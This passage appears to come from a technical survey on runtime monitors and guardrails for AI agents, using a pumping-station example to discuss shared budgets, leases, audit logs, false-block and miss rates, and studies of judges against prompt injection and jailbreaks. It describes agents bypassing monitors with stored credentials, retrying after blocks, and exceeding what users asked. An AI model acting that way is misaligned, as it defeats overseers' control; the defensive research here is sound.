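Suppose R2 covers five stations, which may spend a combined 500 euros a day. If each station stores the full limit and the links fail, the stations could spend 2,500 euros in total, even though each monitor correctly applies the 500-euro limit to its own station.

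*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows why no local check can stop isolated stations from overspending a shared budget. Suppose 100 euros remain and two stations are cut off. The first station cannot detect whether the second has spent the money, so if both may spend it while isolated, they can spend 200 euros in total. An isolated station can spend safely only if it has been assigned an amount in advance that no other station can use.

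With 100 euros each per day, the five stations cannot exceed 500 in total. But a station that needs a 180-euro bearing cannot buy it, even if the other four have spent nothing. Headquarters could instead give 300 euros to the station with the worst link and keep 200 in a pool, from which well-connected stations request money for each order. Because the limit is daily, a station's unused money is unavailable to the others only until midnight. A station that may be offline overnight would also need a signed share for the next day.

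Headquarters can move money between stations once they are connected, provided it deducts the amount from one before crediting it to another. This is harder when nobody knows the outcome of an order. In Zhu and Wang's example, two agents are each allowed one payment. The first agent pays. The second sends its payment but receives no reply, so the software treats the payment as failed and returns the allowance. The first agent then spends this allowance, and the delayed payment also goes through. The agents have now made three payments on two allowances, although each step looked reasonable.

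Their remedy is to keep an uncertain order charged until there is reliable evidence of its outcome. The total always has to balance:

available + in transfer + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off = issued

If the stations have spent 120 euros and the 180-euro order for the bearing is still uncertain, only 200 of the 500 euros remain available. The system does not release the 180 euros just because time has passed. If the outcome never becomes known, the system writes them off permanently.

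Zhu and Wang tested their design by searching a limited set of possible event sequences and by crashing two database processes at awkward moments. The tests also detected a deliberately faulty version that refunded orders after a timeout. The guarantee depends on a gateway that checks each order's permit and recognises repeated orders. Orders placed by telephone would not count against the limit.

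### A test of decisions made away from the centre

Salas (2026), in *Authority at Commit Time*, tested what happens when several gateways each approve actions using their own stored copy of the rules. He ran three gateways with three coordinating servers, which kept a shared record by majority vote. The gateways had leases and clocks with a declared maximum error. They also held back affected actions around a rule change, checked whether they had received the new rules, and used a unique identifier for each action to prevent duplicates. A separate clock, which the gateways could not read, timed what actually happened.

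The design worked under healthy conditions. In 16 runs, the gateways carried out 60 actions, none of them outdated, premature or duplicated. They recovered from an interrupted connection in 44 ms. During a rule change, the gateways used different versions of the rules for 174 ms, within the permitted maximum of 385 ms.

Salas then set a gateway's clock wrong by more than its declared error. The first attempt was inconclusive because response times did not show when the action had taken effect, so he repeated the test and timestamped the effect. New rules were due at 800 ms. A gateway that relied on time alone acted at about 774 ms, almost 26 ms early. A gateway with the full set of protections refused the same action because it had not yet received the new rules.

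He also disabled a majority of the coordinating servers. No wrong action followed, but recovery took 545 ms, longer than the 500 ms deadline he had set beforehand.

The gateways and servers ran as local processes without a long-distance network, and Salas devised the scenarios. Sixty actions without an error are also too few to establish a low error rate. Even if they had been independent samples of real work, a true error rate of about 5% could have produced the same result.

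For a single pumping station, the clock failure is more relevant than the loss of a majority, because one monitor does not have to agree with others. An error of 26 ms hardly matters for a valve, but a monitor whose clock is ten minutes fast could apply new rules ten minutes early, and one whose clock is ten minutes slow could extend an expired lease by ten minutes. Waiting until the new rules arrive prevents their early use but cannot reveal a withdrawal that never reached the station.

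### Should an isolated agent wait?

Salas concludes that a central service should make the final decision wherever it can mediate every action. An agent that loses contact may continue to compute and queue proposals, but none takes effect until the service has checked it against current rules. He argues that organisations already know how to handle outages with backup servers and recovery plans, whereas letting isolated agents act on stored rules would avoid a visible outage but create hidden disagreements about what the rules were.

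Sharma and Shah's design lets work continue at the edge during an intermittent connection, within limits set by the lease, the capability (the kind of action) and its risk class. High-risk actions should have short-lived permissions and an online check. Sharma and Shah propose an architecture but report no measurements, so of the two papers only Salas includes a test, and it is small.

For example, a pipe might burst below valve 3 at 21:50, while the link is down from 21:30 to 23:00. If headquarters normally approves every valve command, the agent's request to close the valve must wait 70 minutes under Salas's rule. No outdated action occurs, but the street floods. The delay itself causes the damage, so Salas's treatment of safety and availability as separate properties does not hold in this case.

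The other proposal can have the same problem. With a 15-minute lease last renewed at 21:28, permission ends at 21:43 and the monitor blocks the closing too. Closing would need its own, longer lease. The operator might let permission to close valve 3 last up to 48 hours offline and permission to open it only 15 minutes, while new orders wait for the link to return. Sharma and Shah allow this division but leave its details open, because they defer the full classification of side effects to a later document.

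The drawback of the longer lease is that the agent could still close the valve up to 48 hours after a withdrawal, so the operator would have to write an exception into R3. Closing the valve can also do harm, for example if the pipe supplies a hospital or fire hydrants. The choice depends partly on whether the valve is safer open or closed at a particular site, and on whether a separate device already closes it after a burst, in which case the agent can wait.

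The two positions overlap, since Salas accepts local decisions where an agent has to work while disconnected, though he recommends delegating as little as possible. His default is better for orders and messages, which are rarely urgent. A narrow offline permission seems preferable for closing valve 3 if no separate device can close it.

When the link returns, the isolated machine in Salas's design first reports the last rules and decisions it received, and the central service replies with whatever has changed. Queued proposals affected by those changes must start again, and the others still need a current check. If the service had already accepted an order before the link failed, it matches the order's identifier and returns the earlier result, so the supplier does not ship two gaskets.

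### Records made during an outage

While the link is down, headquarters cannot follow what the agent does. Zhan and colleagues measured such a gap in their home-automation testbed by switching off Wi-Fi on a phone running one of the agents. The first message got through over a USB connection after 35.7 seconds. Network recovery took 33.6 seconds of that time. Reconnecting to the message broker took only about 9 ms in a separate test, so faster messaging software would hardly have shortened the gap.

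During those 35.7 seconds, the phone could not receive commands or upload its log, and nobody could monitor it. An agent taking four actions a minute could take two or three in that time. This was a single measurement in a home, but a storm could cut off a pumping station for hours.

The station therefore has to keep its own log and upload it later. Chaining the entries by hash, as Fatmi does, exposes later edits, but someone could still delete the last ten entries and leave a shorter chain that looks valid. Oswal and Cadeddu note that a set of individually valid records may still be incomplete. An export from their system states which period it covers and whether the record is complete. If the system cannot tell whether it is complete, the answer must default to "no", which they initially got wrong.

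They also concede that an operator with access to both the database and the signing key could rewrite the whole history and sign it again, and only someone with an earlier copy could detect the change. The station could guard against both problems by sending the hash of its latest log entry with every lease renewal. Headquarters would then have a new hash every 5 minutes to check the log against, so nobody could alter earlier entries unnoticed. Entries made during an outage would remain vulnerable until the link returned.

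A log entry can also contain evidence for the decision. In AgentBound, Kaul and colleagues create a signed receipt for each decision. It contains the action, the permission used, the version and hash of the rules, the individual judgments and the outcome. The agent signs the receipt, then the monitoring service signs both the receipt and the agent's signature, so later changes to either can be detected. In their example, an advertising agent tries to launch a campaign. Its permission allows this, but the owner's rules require a review, so the receipt records that a person must approve the launch.

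An auditor can later retrieve the same versions of the rules, repeat the decision and compare the result. For R1, this works only if the receipt also records the pressure at the time. The auditor may not be able to reproduce a verdict under R4, because the judge may answer differently on another run. Kaul and colleagues have not yet published results. At an offline station, the local monitor would have to sign the receipts itself, so they would be only as trustworthy as the monitor and its key.

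Under R3, timestamps also may not show whether an action came before or after permission was withdrawn. Suppose headquarters withdrew permission at 14:03:05 and the station's log shows valve 3 opening at 14:03:10. If the station's clock could be wrong by 30 seconds, the valve may have opened first. Sharma and Shah include the clock's uncertainty in each record. When the possible times of two events overlap, they rely on other evidence of order, such as which message the monitor had received before it decided.

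### Comparing the log with an independent journal

Even a perfect log does not contain actions that bypassed the monitor, such as an order placed with a stored supplier password. Such an order still appears in the supplier's records, so headquarters can check those for orders without a matching permit.

Salas tested this kind of comparison in a separate study. A central service approved actions and passed them to an outside service that kept its own journal. When every action went through the central service, both records showed 18 actions. Salas then added eight actions that bypassed the central service by using a direct credential. The journal showed 26 actions, but the central record still showed 18, with no sign that any were missing. A program that compared the two records found all eight within 61 to 130 ms but reversed none of them. It raised no false alarms in the run without bypasses.

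All services ran on one host, and the requests came from recorded language model outputs. The journal contained every action by design, which made the comparison easier than it would be in practice. The comparison would not have detected an action missing from both records.

At the pumping station, the valve controller's position log could serve as the journal for R1 if the agent cannot write to it. The supplier's list of orders could serve for R2, and the mail provider's record of sent messages for R4. The station can compare valve movements on site even during an outage, but it has to wait for the link to return before it can compare orders and messages. It might therefore discover an unauthorised order the next morning, perhaps still in time to cancel it, but it could not recall a message.

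## How often monitors block permitted actions and miss forbidden ones

Comparing records can reveal actions that bypassed the monitor, but not whether the monitor handled the others correctly. Measuring that requires both the share of permitted actions it blocks (the *false-block rate*) and the share of forbidden actions it allows (the *miss rate*). Neither rate is much use alone, since a monitor that blocks every action has a miss rate of zero.

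Both rates depend on what counts as permitted. Suppose the operator replaces the old pipes and now accepts valve openings at up to 6 bar, but nobody updates R1, which still blocks openings above 5 bar. Over the next month, the agent proposes 1,000 openings that the operator would want, 60 of them above 5 bar, and the monitor blocks those 60. The monitor made no mistakes according to the text of R1, but its false-block rate is 6% when measured against what the operator wants.

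### Where false blocks come from

The rule in that example forbids more than its owner intends. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) report a similar case in *AEGIS*. Their firewall, Aegis, searches the arguments of each tool call for 22 patterns typical of attacks and then checks the call against the owner's policies. In a test, it blocked six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). All six were ordinary database queries that joined conditions with "or". The pattern matcher worked as specified, but a pattern meant for database attacks also matched that "or".

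Outdated or wrong facts can cause a false block even if the rule is right. If headquarters adds valve 6 to the list while the link is down, the station's monitor still blocks the agent from opening it, although R1 now permits this. A pressure sensor stuck at 5.4 bar causes false blocks for every valve. Laboratory tests usually supply correct facts with each action, so their false-block rates don't include these errors.

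A judge can also misread an action. Suppose the agent asks a supplier to deliver a gasket to "Anna Weir", the name of the site. The judge for R4 might mistake this for a person's name and block the message, even though the rule is sensible and the facts are current.

An operator can often tell these causes apart by replaying a blocked action from the log. If the action passes with current facts, the original facts were out of date. If it still fails and no judge was used, the rule caused the error. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, a better judge would not have prevented any of Aegis's six false blocks.

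### How much 500 calls can show

The rate of six in 500 comes from a sample, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 2.6%. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in its test, but a monitor that misses 6% of such attacks would still have about a 5% chance of blocking all 48.

These ranges account only for chance. Yuan and colleagues took their harmless calls from workflows that resemble production, but the rate of false blocks would be far above 1.2% at a station whose agent constantly searches a parts database with "or" conditions, and might be zero if the agent never does. The 48 attacks came from documented techniques, so the result is little evidence of how the system handles unfamiliar ones, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge it may miss.

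### Why most blocks can be wrong

Forbidden actions are usually rare, so even a fairly accurate monitor can be wrong about most of the actions it blocks. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, 10 of them forbidden, and the monitor blocks 1.2% of permitted actions and misses 5% of forbidden ones. On average, it blocks 9.5 of the forbidden actions and about 120 of the 9,990 permitted ones, so only about 7% of its blocks are correct.

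In general, if a share q of all actions is forbidden, f is the false-block rate and m the miss rate, the share of blocks that are right is

q(1 − m) / (q(1 − m) + (1 − q)f)

The following table keeps the miss rate at 5%.

| Forbidden actions in 10,000 | False-block rate | False blocks | Correct blocks | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2% | 120 | 9.5 | 7% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10 | 9.5 | 49% |
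| 100 | 1.2% | 119 | 95 | 44% |
| 1 | 1.2% | 120 | 0.95 | 0.8% |

Halving the miss rate would hardly change the first row, because at most 10 blocks can be correct. At four actions a minute, the agent takes 10,000 actions in about 42 hours. Someone at headquarters who was notified of every block would see a false one every 21 minutes and a correct one about every four and a half hours.

The monitor still stops nearly all forbidden actions. Whether that is worth 120 false blocks depends on how much harm each one does. Blocking a gasket order does little, but blocking a valve opening while the pressure is falling could do a lot.

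A rate per action also understates how often a user runs into a false block, because a task consists of many actions. With 1.2% per action and independent errors, the chance of at least one false block in a 20-action task is

1 − 0.988²⁰ ≈ 21%

*Beyond Scaling* predicts that a common task will involve 50 to 100 actions. Over that many actions, the chance of at least one false block is 45% to 70%. To keep that chance below 5% over 100 actions, the monitor would need a false-block rate of about 0.05% per action.

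Errors are often correlated. All of Aegis's false blocks came from one pattern, so they would probably cluster in tasks that involve many database searches. Fewer tasks would then have a false block than if the errors were independent, but some would have one after another, and the agent might be unable to finish them.

The chance of at least one miss grows in a similar way if an agent keeps trying. Ray gives the probability that at least one of H forbidden proposals gets through as 1 − (1 − m)^H, where m is the miss rate and errors are again independent. At a miss rate of 5%, an agent that makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Repeating an identical request doesn't help against a fixed rule. Both formulas become less reliable once the agent changes its proposals in response to blocks.

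### The frontier between the two errors

A judge usually returns a score, and the monitor blocks every action whose score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more forbidden actions but also blocks more permitted ones. In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out the best tradeoff between two such errors. Ray applies their result to monitors.

Suppose the judge for R4 can distinguish only three kinds of message to outsiders (the figures are invented):

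| The message contains | Share of forbidden messages | Share of permitted messages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's name or phone number | 70% | 5% | 14 |
| A location but no name | 25% | 35% | 0.7 |
| Neither | 5% | 60% | 0.08 |

The best rule blocks the kinds of message with the highest ratio first and continues until the miss rate is low enough. If it blocks only messages with names, it misses 30% of the forbidden messages and blocks 5% of the permitted ones. If it also blocks messages with locations, it misses 5% of the forbidden messages and blocks 40% of the permitted ones. To reach a miss rate of 10%, it blocks all messages with names and a random 80% of those with locations, which gives a false-block rate of 33%.

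No other rule that relies on these three kinds does better. Any alternative must let through some messages with a high ratio and block others with a lower one, so it makes more false blocks for each violation it catches. For example, blocking names and "neither" misses 25% of forbidden actions and blocks 65% of permitted ones. The best achievable pairs of error rates form the *error frontier*. A new threshold or a vote over several verdicts can select a point on the frontier, but cannot get below it without more information.

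If the monitor also has a list of the operator's own sites, it can separate them from private addresses. Private addresses appear in 22% of the forbidden messages and 2% of the permitted ones, while the operator's sites account for the remaining 3% and 33%. Blocking names and private addresses then misses 8% of forbidden messages, slightly less than in the earlier 10% case, and blocks 7% of permitted ones, down from a third.

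Some information does not help, such as the time of day if forbidden and permitted messages leave at the same hours. The theorem also describes the best possible use of information, and an actual judge may do much worse. A better model can therefore outperform a weaker one that reads the same text, and extra text can make a particular judge worse.

Ray tested whether judges can use information about who gave an instruction. The two versions in each of 123 pairs had the same action and text, but the instruction came from the user in one and from a tool's output, which has no authority over the agent, in the other. A judge given only the action cannot distinguish them. When given the context, a model with 7 billion parameters assigned the unauthorised version a higher risk score in 116 pairs. A model with 3 billion parameters did so in 15 pairs and gave both versions the same score in the other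 108. A model with half a billion parameters gave both versions the same score in every pair.

### A test of 23 judges

In a separate test, Ray had 23 models score 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, a test collection for agents that encounter planted instructions. Ninety-seven were ordinary user requests and 35 were attackers' goals. The AUC, which is the probability that a model scores a random attacker's goal higher than a random user request, ranged from 66% to 86%, where guessing would give 50%. Larger models did not consistently do better, and after correction for the number of comparisons, no model was demonstrably better than Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from 2024 that reached 81%.

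Ray then used conformal calibration to set each judge's threshold for a target miss rate. The method sorts n known violations by score and puts the threshold at the k-th lowest score, where k is (n + 1) times the target, rounded down. If a new violation is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, it falls below the threshold with probability at most k/(n + 1), so the average miss rate stays within the target.

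With a target of missing at most 10% of violations, Gemma-2-9B missed 1% but blocked 78% of permitted requests (interval 66% to 90%). With a 20% target, it missed about 14% of violations, but the upper bound on that rate was 26%, so the test could not confirm that it met the target.

With a 5% target, all 23 judges blocked everything because the sample was too small, and an excellent judge would have done the same. Each calibration used about half of the 35 violations, and 18 × 0.05 is 0.9, which rounds down to zero. This leaves the method with no score to use as a threshold, so it blocks every request. It needs at least 19 violations for a 5% target and 99 for a 1% target. The small sample also affects the 10% result. There the product rounds down to 1, which puts the threshold at the lowest score of any calibration violation, so a single harmless-looking attack was enough to lower it.

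These were older models, the newest from late 2025, and they judged instructions without seeing the conversation or the tool outputs. Some of the attackers' goals do not look suspicious out of context. When Ray applied the same method with the same 10% target to 60 hand-written tool calls, a 7-billion-parameter judge blocked only 3% of the permitted ones and missed 6% of the violations. The 78% is therefore a poor guide to how a current judge with proper context would perform at the station, but it shows that keeping the miss rate low can mean blocking many permitted actions when the judge has little context.

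### Six guardrails for household robots

Developers usually test their monitors on different cases, so the published rates are hard to compare. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six guardrails on the same simulated household robot, using 300 safe tasks and 300 unsafe instructions, such as ones that would start a fire. They used five attack methods to disguise the unsafe instructions and get them past the robot's planning model.

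Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard are trained classifiers that check either the instruction or the finished plan. In MADRA, several language models debate whether an instruction is safe. RoboGuard checks the plan against logical rules, which a language model adapts to the scene, and asks for a new plan if it finds a violation. AgentSpec and RoboSafe check each action just before the robot carries it out. AgentSpec uses fixed rules, while RoboSafe uses rules that a language model generates.

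The *bypass rate* is the share of attacks in which the guardrail never intervened, averaged over the five methods. *Harm* is the share of attacks in which the robot caused the damage. The *delay ratio* compares the time for safe tasks with and without the guardrail. It includes tasks that the guardrail cut short, so it can be near 1 even if checking adds delay.

With GPT-4o as the planning model and no guardrail, 47.7% of attacks caused harm and the robot completed 64.8% of the safe tasks. The classifiers in these tables received only text. A dash marks a value that Wang and colleagues give only as a bar in a chart.

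| Guardrail, GPT-4o | Checks | Bypass rate | Harm | Safe tasks blocked | Safe tasks completed | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | instruction | 40.0% | 20.1% | 2.7% | – | about 1 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | plan | 44.4% | 21.2% | 21.7% | 53.0% | about 1 |
| EMBGuard | instruction | 33.1% | 19.7% | – | – | 0.96 |
| EMBGuard | plan | 38.0% | 19.6% | 31.1% | 45.8% | about 1 |
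| MADRA | instruction | 22.1% | 13.4% | – | – | 2.67 |
| RoboGuard | plan | 82.1% | 23.9% | – | – | 2.77 |
| AgentSpec | each action | 80.5% | 35.6% | 3.4% | 63.8% | 1.03 |
| RoboSafe | each action | 7.2% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 11.3% | 4.45 |

With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planning model, the figures without a guardrail were 41.9% harm and 61.9% of safe tasks completed.

| Guardrail, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Checks | Bypass rate | Harm | Safe tasks blocked | Safe tasks completed | Delay ratio |
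|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | instruction | 40.3% | 17.7% | 2.7% | 59.2% | 0.9–2.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | plan | 48.3% | 20.2% | 18.4% | – | 0.91 |
| EMBGuard | instruction | 32.1% | 17.5% | 18.1% | – | 0.9–2.2 |
| EMBGuard | plan | 40.3% | 18.2% | 26.8% | 45.2% | 0.9–2.2 |
| MADRA | instruction | 47.9% | 24.6% | 5.7% | – | 4.70 |
| RoboGuard | plan | 92.7% | 23.7% | 3.3% | – | 15.05 |
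| AgentSpec | each action | 79.9% | 31.6% | 3.7% | – | slightly above 1 |
| RoboSafe | each action | 22.5% | 15.1% | 74.9% | 20.7% | 20.40 |

RoboSafe prevented the most harm with both planning models, but partly because its generated rules were too broad and stopped nearly everything. AgentSpec barely disrupts safe tasks, but its fixed rules cover only the hazards that someone wrote down, and about four in five attacks fell outside them.

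RoboGuard's bypass rate with GPT-4o was 82%, although it stopped nearly all unsafe plans in the results that Qin and colleagues cite. If RoboGuard had intervened in only the remaining 18% of attacks, harm could have fallen from 47.7% to about 30% at most, but it fell to 23.9%. The bypass rate may therefore not account for plans that RoboGuard sent back for revision, in which case it is not comparable with the other monitors' rates.

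MADRA's bypass rate was more than twice as high with one planning model as with the other, even though MADRA checks only the instruction. Wang and colleagues suggest that the attacks differed because some of them adapt to the planning model. This probably does not fully explain the gap, since Llama Guard's bypass rate when checking instructions was almost the same with both models.

The comparison also tested whether the robot's camera image helps the classifiers. With GPT-4o, adding the image to EMBGuard's plan check lowered false blocks from 31.1% to 19.4% but raised the bypass rate from 38.0% to 66.2%. Randomly ignoring 38% of the text-only warnings would have lowered false blocks by the same amount, with a bypass rate of about 61%. Adding the image was therefore a worse way to reduce false blocks than discarding warnings at random, even though it gave the classifier more information.

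Small differences in the tables mean little, since the gap between blocking 2.7% and 3.4% of safe tasks is about two tasks. Half of the test instructions were unsafe, which would be unusual in a household. If one instruction in 1,000 were an attack, only about 2% of the blocks by Llama Guard's instruction check would be correct.

### A judge in daily use

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode in which a judge, instead of the user, decides whether to approve risky actions. The judge first runs a quick check that leans towards blocking, then uses a slower check that reasons in writing to review only the actions the first one flagged. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports Anthropic's own figures for the error rates.

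| | False blocks, 10,000 real calls by employees | Misses, 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check removed about 95% of the false blocks but more than doubled the misses. The 17% miss rate represents about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly determined what the user had consented to. For instance, it treated a request to clean up some code as permission to overwrite the shared history.

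The judge reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' outputs. Including these made it worse at catching actions that exceeded the request. Leaving out the user's messages as well reduced the misses further, but the judge then blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test with deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a much higher miss rate. Its abstract attributes this particularly to file edits, which auto mode allows inside a project without sending them to the judge. According to a besthub.dev summary of the test, *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode allowed 115 of 142 forbidden actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 permitted ones (20%). Of its 49 blocks, 27 (55%) were correct, compared with 7% in the pumping-station calculation. The share is higher only because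 more than half of the actions in the test were forbidden.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's ordinary permission prompts. It also reports that 62% of users have at some point switched to a mode without prompts or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start without prompts. Because these prompts only ask for approval, the figures do not measure reactions to false blocks, but they suggest that many people will switch off a safeguard that often interrupts them for no good reason. At Gusto, which uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions contain at least one block, but Anthropic does not say how many of those blocks were correct.

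### What a usable report of error rates contains

These error rates use different units. Aegis's 1.2% is per tool call, while AgentSpec's 3.4% in the robot study and MobileGrail's 15.7% of legitimate tasks interrupted are per task. If a robot task takes ten actions and errors are independent, AgentSpec's rate is about 0.35% per action, less than a third of Aegis's. Operators may care most about false blocks per day, and calculating that also requires the number of actions per day.

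The report should also describe where the permitted cases came from. Dingeto and Leeney give separate results for two sources. Their classifier, which checks tool outputs for planted instructions, flagged none of 110 harmless outputs from realistic agent runs and one of 404 synthetic ones. Another openly available guard flagged 13.6% of the same 110 outputs.

The share of forbidden actions that a monitor misses can depend heavily on the test cases. Dingeto and Leeney's classifier missed under 1% of attacks on services it had not seen in training, but 14.5% of attacks written by a model whose attacks were not in its training data. Ray found that Llama Guard 3 blocked about a tenth of the permitted cases in two collections, but missed 15% of the violations in one and 46% in the other. These rates cover attackers who try to deceive the specific monitor only if the test included them.

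Both error rates must refer to the same operating point, meaning the threshold and settings that the monitor will use. The AUC can't replace them, since three of Ray's judges had an AUC of about 81% but quite different miss rates where false blocks were low. Ray suggests stating a target, such as at most 5% misses with at most 10% false blocks. Ray also asks developers to report whether the agent can see that the monitor has blocked it, since this may change what the agent proposes next.

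Each rate needs a confidence interval. Dingeto and Leeney state that zero errors in 110 cases allows a true rate of up to 2.7%. As a rule of thumb, if a test of n cases produces no errors, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n. Showing that a monitor misses at most 5% of forbidden actions therefore takes about 60 forbidden cases with no misses, and showing that it misses at most 1% takes about 300. A 100-action task would need a false-block rate of 0.05%, and showing that a monitor achieves this takes about 6,000 permitted actions with no false blocks.

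For R4, a usable statement could read: "At threshold 0.6, the judge blocked 9 of 2,400 messages that staff had reviewed and would have sent (0.4%, interval 0.2% to 0.7%). It allowed 3 of 80 test messages that contained personal data (3.8%, interval 1% to 10%)." The operator could multiply the first rate by the station's daily message count to estimate daily false blocks. The second interval is wide, so the operator might want more test messages before letting the agent write freely to outsiders.

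## What happens after an action is blocked

After the monitor blocks an action at the pumping station, the water keeps moving and the agent keeps proposing actions, but error rates don't measure what happens next. The monitor can refuse the action and explain why, substitute a permitted action, hand control to a simpler controller, ask a person, or stop the agent. Each response is safe only under certain conditions.

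### Refusing and explaining

Refusing an action is safe if nothing gets much worse without it. That is usually true under R2 and R4, since a gasket order or a message to an outsider can wait for hours. The refusal should include the rule and what it would still permit, for example "R2: 80 euros left today", so that the agent can choose a cheaper part. MobileGrail's explanations helped its agent in this way. Without an explanation, the agent has to guess, and it may repeat the request or look for another route.

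Blocking a protective action can cause the harm that the rules exist to prevent. Suppose a pump upstream of valve 3 sticks at full speed, and the pressure in the pipe below the valve reaches 5.4 bar and keeps rising. The agent proposes to close valve 3, but its lease expired a minute ago, so the monitor blocks the command under R3 and the pipe bursts. An auditor would count this as a correct block. The pipe would also burst if the monitor blocked the command because a sensor had failed. The operator can find such cases in advance by working out what would happen if each action on the agent's list never took place.

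### How the agent's reaction changes the error rates

A refusal also affects what the agent proposes next, so error rates measured without a monitor may not hold once the monitor is running. Ray proves this with two hypothetical systems in which an agent makes two proposals. The judge gives every proposal the same score, so it cannot tell forbidden proposals from permitted ones. In both systems, 10% of first proposals are forbidden, and the second proposal is always harmless if the monitor allows the first. Recordings made without a monitor therefore look the same for both systems, and the judge's error rates are the same too.

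The systems differ only after a block. In both, a monitor that must never allow a forbidden action has to block the first proposal, which blocks an average of 0.9 permitted actions per run. In system A, the agent then proposes something harmless, which the monitor can allow. In system B, the agent tries again and, say, half of its new proposals are forbidden, so the monitor must block the second proposal too, which raises the average to 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4. A developer cannot tell from the recordings which system they have, so they must test the agent with the monitor in place.

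A monitor works better if it keeps a record of what it has blocked. In another of Ray's models, 40% of first requests get a high score and 60% get a low one. Of the high-scoring requests, 80% are forbidden, compared with 20% of the low-scoring ones. After a block, the agent makes a second request, which always gets a low score. This second request is forbidden 60% of the time if the first had a high score, but only 2% of the time if the first had a low score. A monitor that blocks high scores and allows low ones lets a forbidden action through in 36% of runs, and two thirds of these failures come from second requests.

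Ray then calculates how few permitted requests a monitor can block while keeping such failures to 5% of runs. The minimum average is 0.55 per run for a monitor that stores the first score, 0.86 for one that uses only the current score and the step number, and 1.14 for one with a fixed threshold.

Ray also ran a real agent, a model with 7 billion parameters, on AgentDojo's banking, travel, team-chat and office tasks, with attackers' instructions planted in the tools' outputs. A gate scored each tool call and dropped those at or above a threshold. There were 949 episodes per condition:

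| | No gate | Lighter gate | Stricter gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Successful attacks | 4.7% | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The stricter gate prevented most attacks largely by blocking most of the agent's work. In the 560 office episodes, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet the stricter gate blocked 85% of calls and task completion fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. The lighter gate's effect on attacks was not statistically significant across the task groups.

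In a separate run, Ray compared the same 389 episodes with and without each gate. For the stricter gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when it was absent. Nine attacks succeeded when it was present, and five of those had failed without it. Ray attributes those five to a blocked call sending the agent down a different path, on which an attack worked. For the lighter gate, 29 attacks succeeded only when it was absent and 22 only when it was present.

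Some of these differences are probably due to chance. Without a gate, 45 attacks succeeded in these 389 episodes in the first run but 38 in the second, because the server running the model did not always give the same output. Comparing two runs without a gate, episode by episode, would show how much of the effect comes from the gate.

A good score in a static test did not guarantee that a judge would be useful as a gate. In Ray's static test of 23 judges, none did demonstrably better than Gemma-2-9B, but as a gate it did not significantly reduce successful attacks at any of three thresholds. At the strictest threshold, it blocked 35% of calls in the banking tasks. Successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 out of 144, while task completion fell from 41% to 33%.

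### Substituting a permitted action

If the agent asks to open valve 3 to 100% but is only allowed to open it to 60%, the monitor could open it to 60% instead. The framework by Qin and colleagues lets a robot grasp an object near people, but with less force and at a lower speed. Substitution is safe if the new action follows the rules and serves the same purpose, and if the agent learns of the change. An agent that didn't know about the change would plan its next steps around a fully open valve. Substitution suits quantities such as a valve opening or a speed. Changing a message's recipient or buying a smaller bearing than the agent requested would probably do more harm than refusing the action.

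Ray calculates that substitution reduces the expected loss per permitted action from α to at most ℓα, where α is the false-block rate, a false block causes a loss of 1, and a substitute causes a loss of at most ℓ. With 5% false blocks and substitutes that cause a fifth of the loss of a block, the expected loss is the same as with 1% false blocks and no substitution. This assumes that a permitted substitute always exists.

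Industrial control has a more developed version. A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small computer that repeatedly reads its sensors, runs its program and sends commands to pumps and valves. Each repetition is called a scan cycle. In *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers*, Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu (2021) note that anyone with network or USB access to a PLC can typically alter its program, so they place a separate device with no internet or USB access between the PLC and the plant.

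This device is a kind of edit automaton, so it can insert commands as well as suppress them. An algorithm generates it from a written rule. Suppose the rule requires the PLC to close valve 3 before the end of any cycle in which it reads more than 5 bar. An infected PLC reads 5.4 bar, sends "open valve 3" and tries to end the cycle without closing the valve. The device suppresses the "open" command and sends "close valve 3" before the cycle ends. A monitor that can only block commands would have suppressed the "open" command but left the valve as it was.

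Lanotte and colleagues prove for their model that the device corrects wrong behaviour, leaves correct behaviour unchanged and never brings the PLC to a standstill. They assume that the sensor readings are genuine. Their case study simulates a water-treatment plant, runs the PLC software on Raspberry Pi computers and includes five kinds of malware.

The design also allows no one to reconfigure the device while it runs, because the device should enforce limits set by the plant's physics, which rarely change. The device is therefore suited to the station's pressure limits but not to the valve list, which headquarters may need to change at short notice.

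### Handing over to a simpler controller

One corrected command may not be enough to get a plant out of danger, so the Simplex architecture includes a second controller that can take over. A complex, unverified controller, here the agent, runs the plant most of the time. A decision module monitors the plant's state and switches to a simple, verified controller before it is too late to recover.

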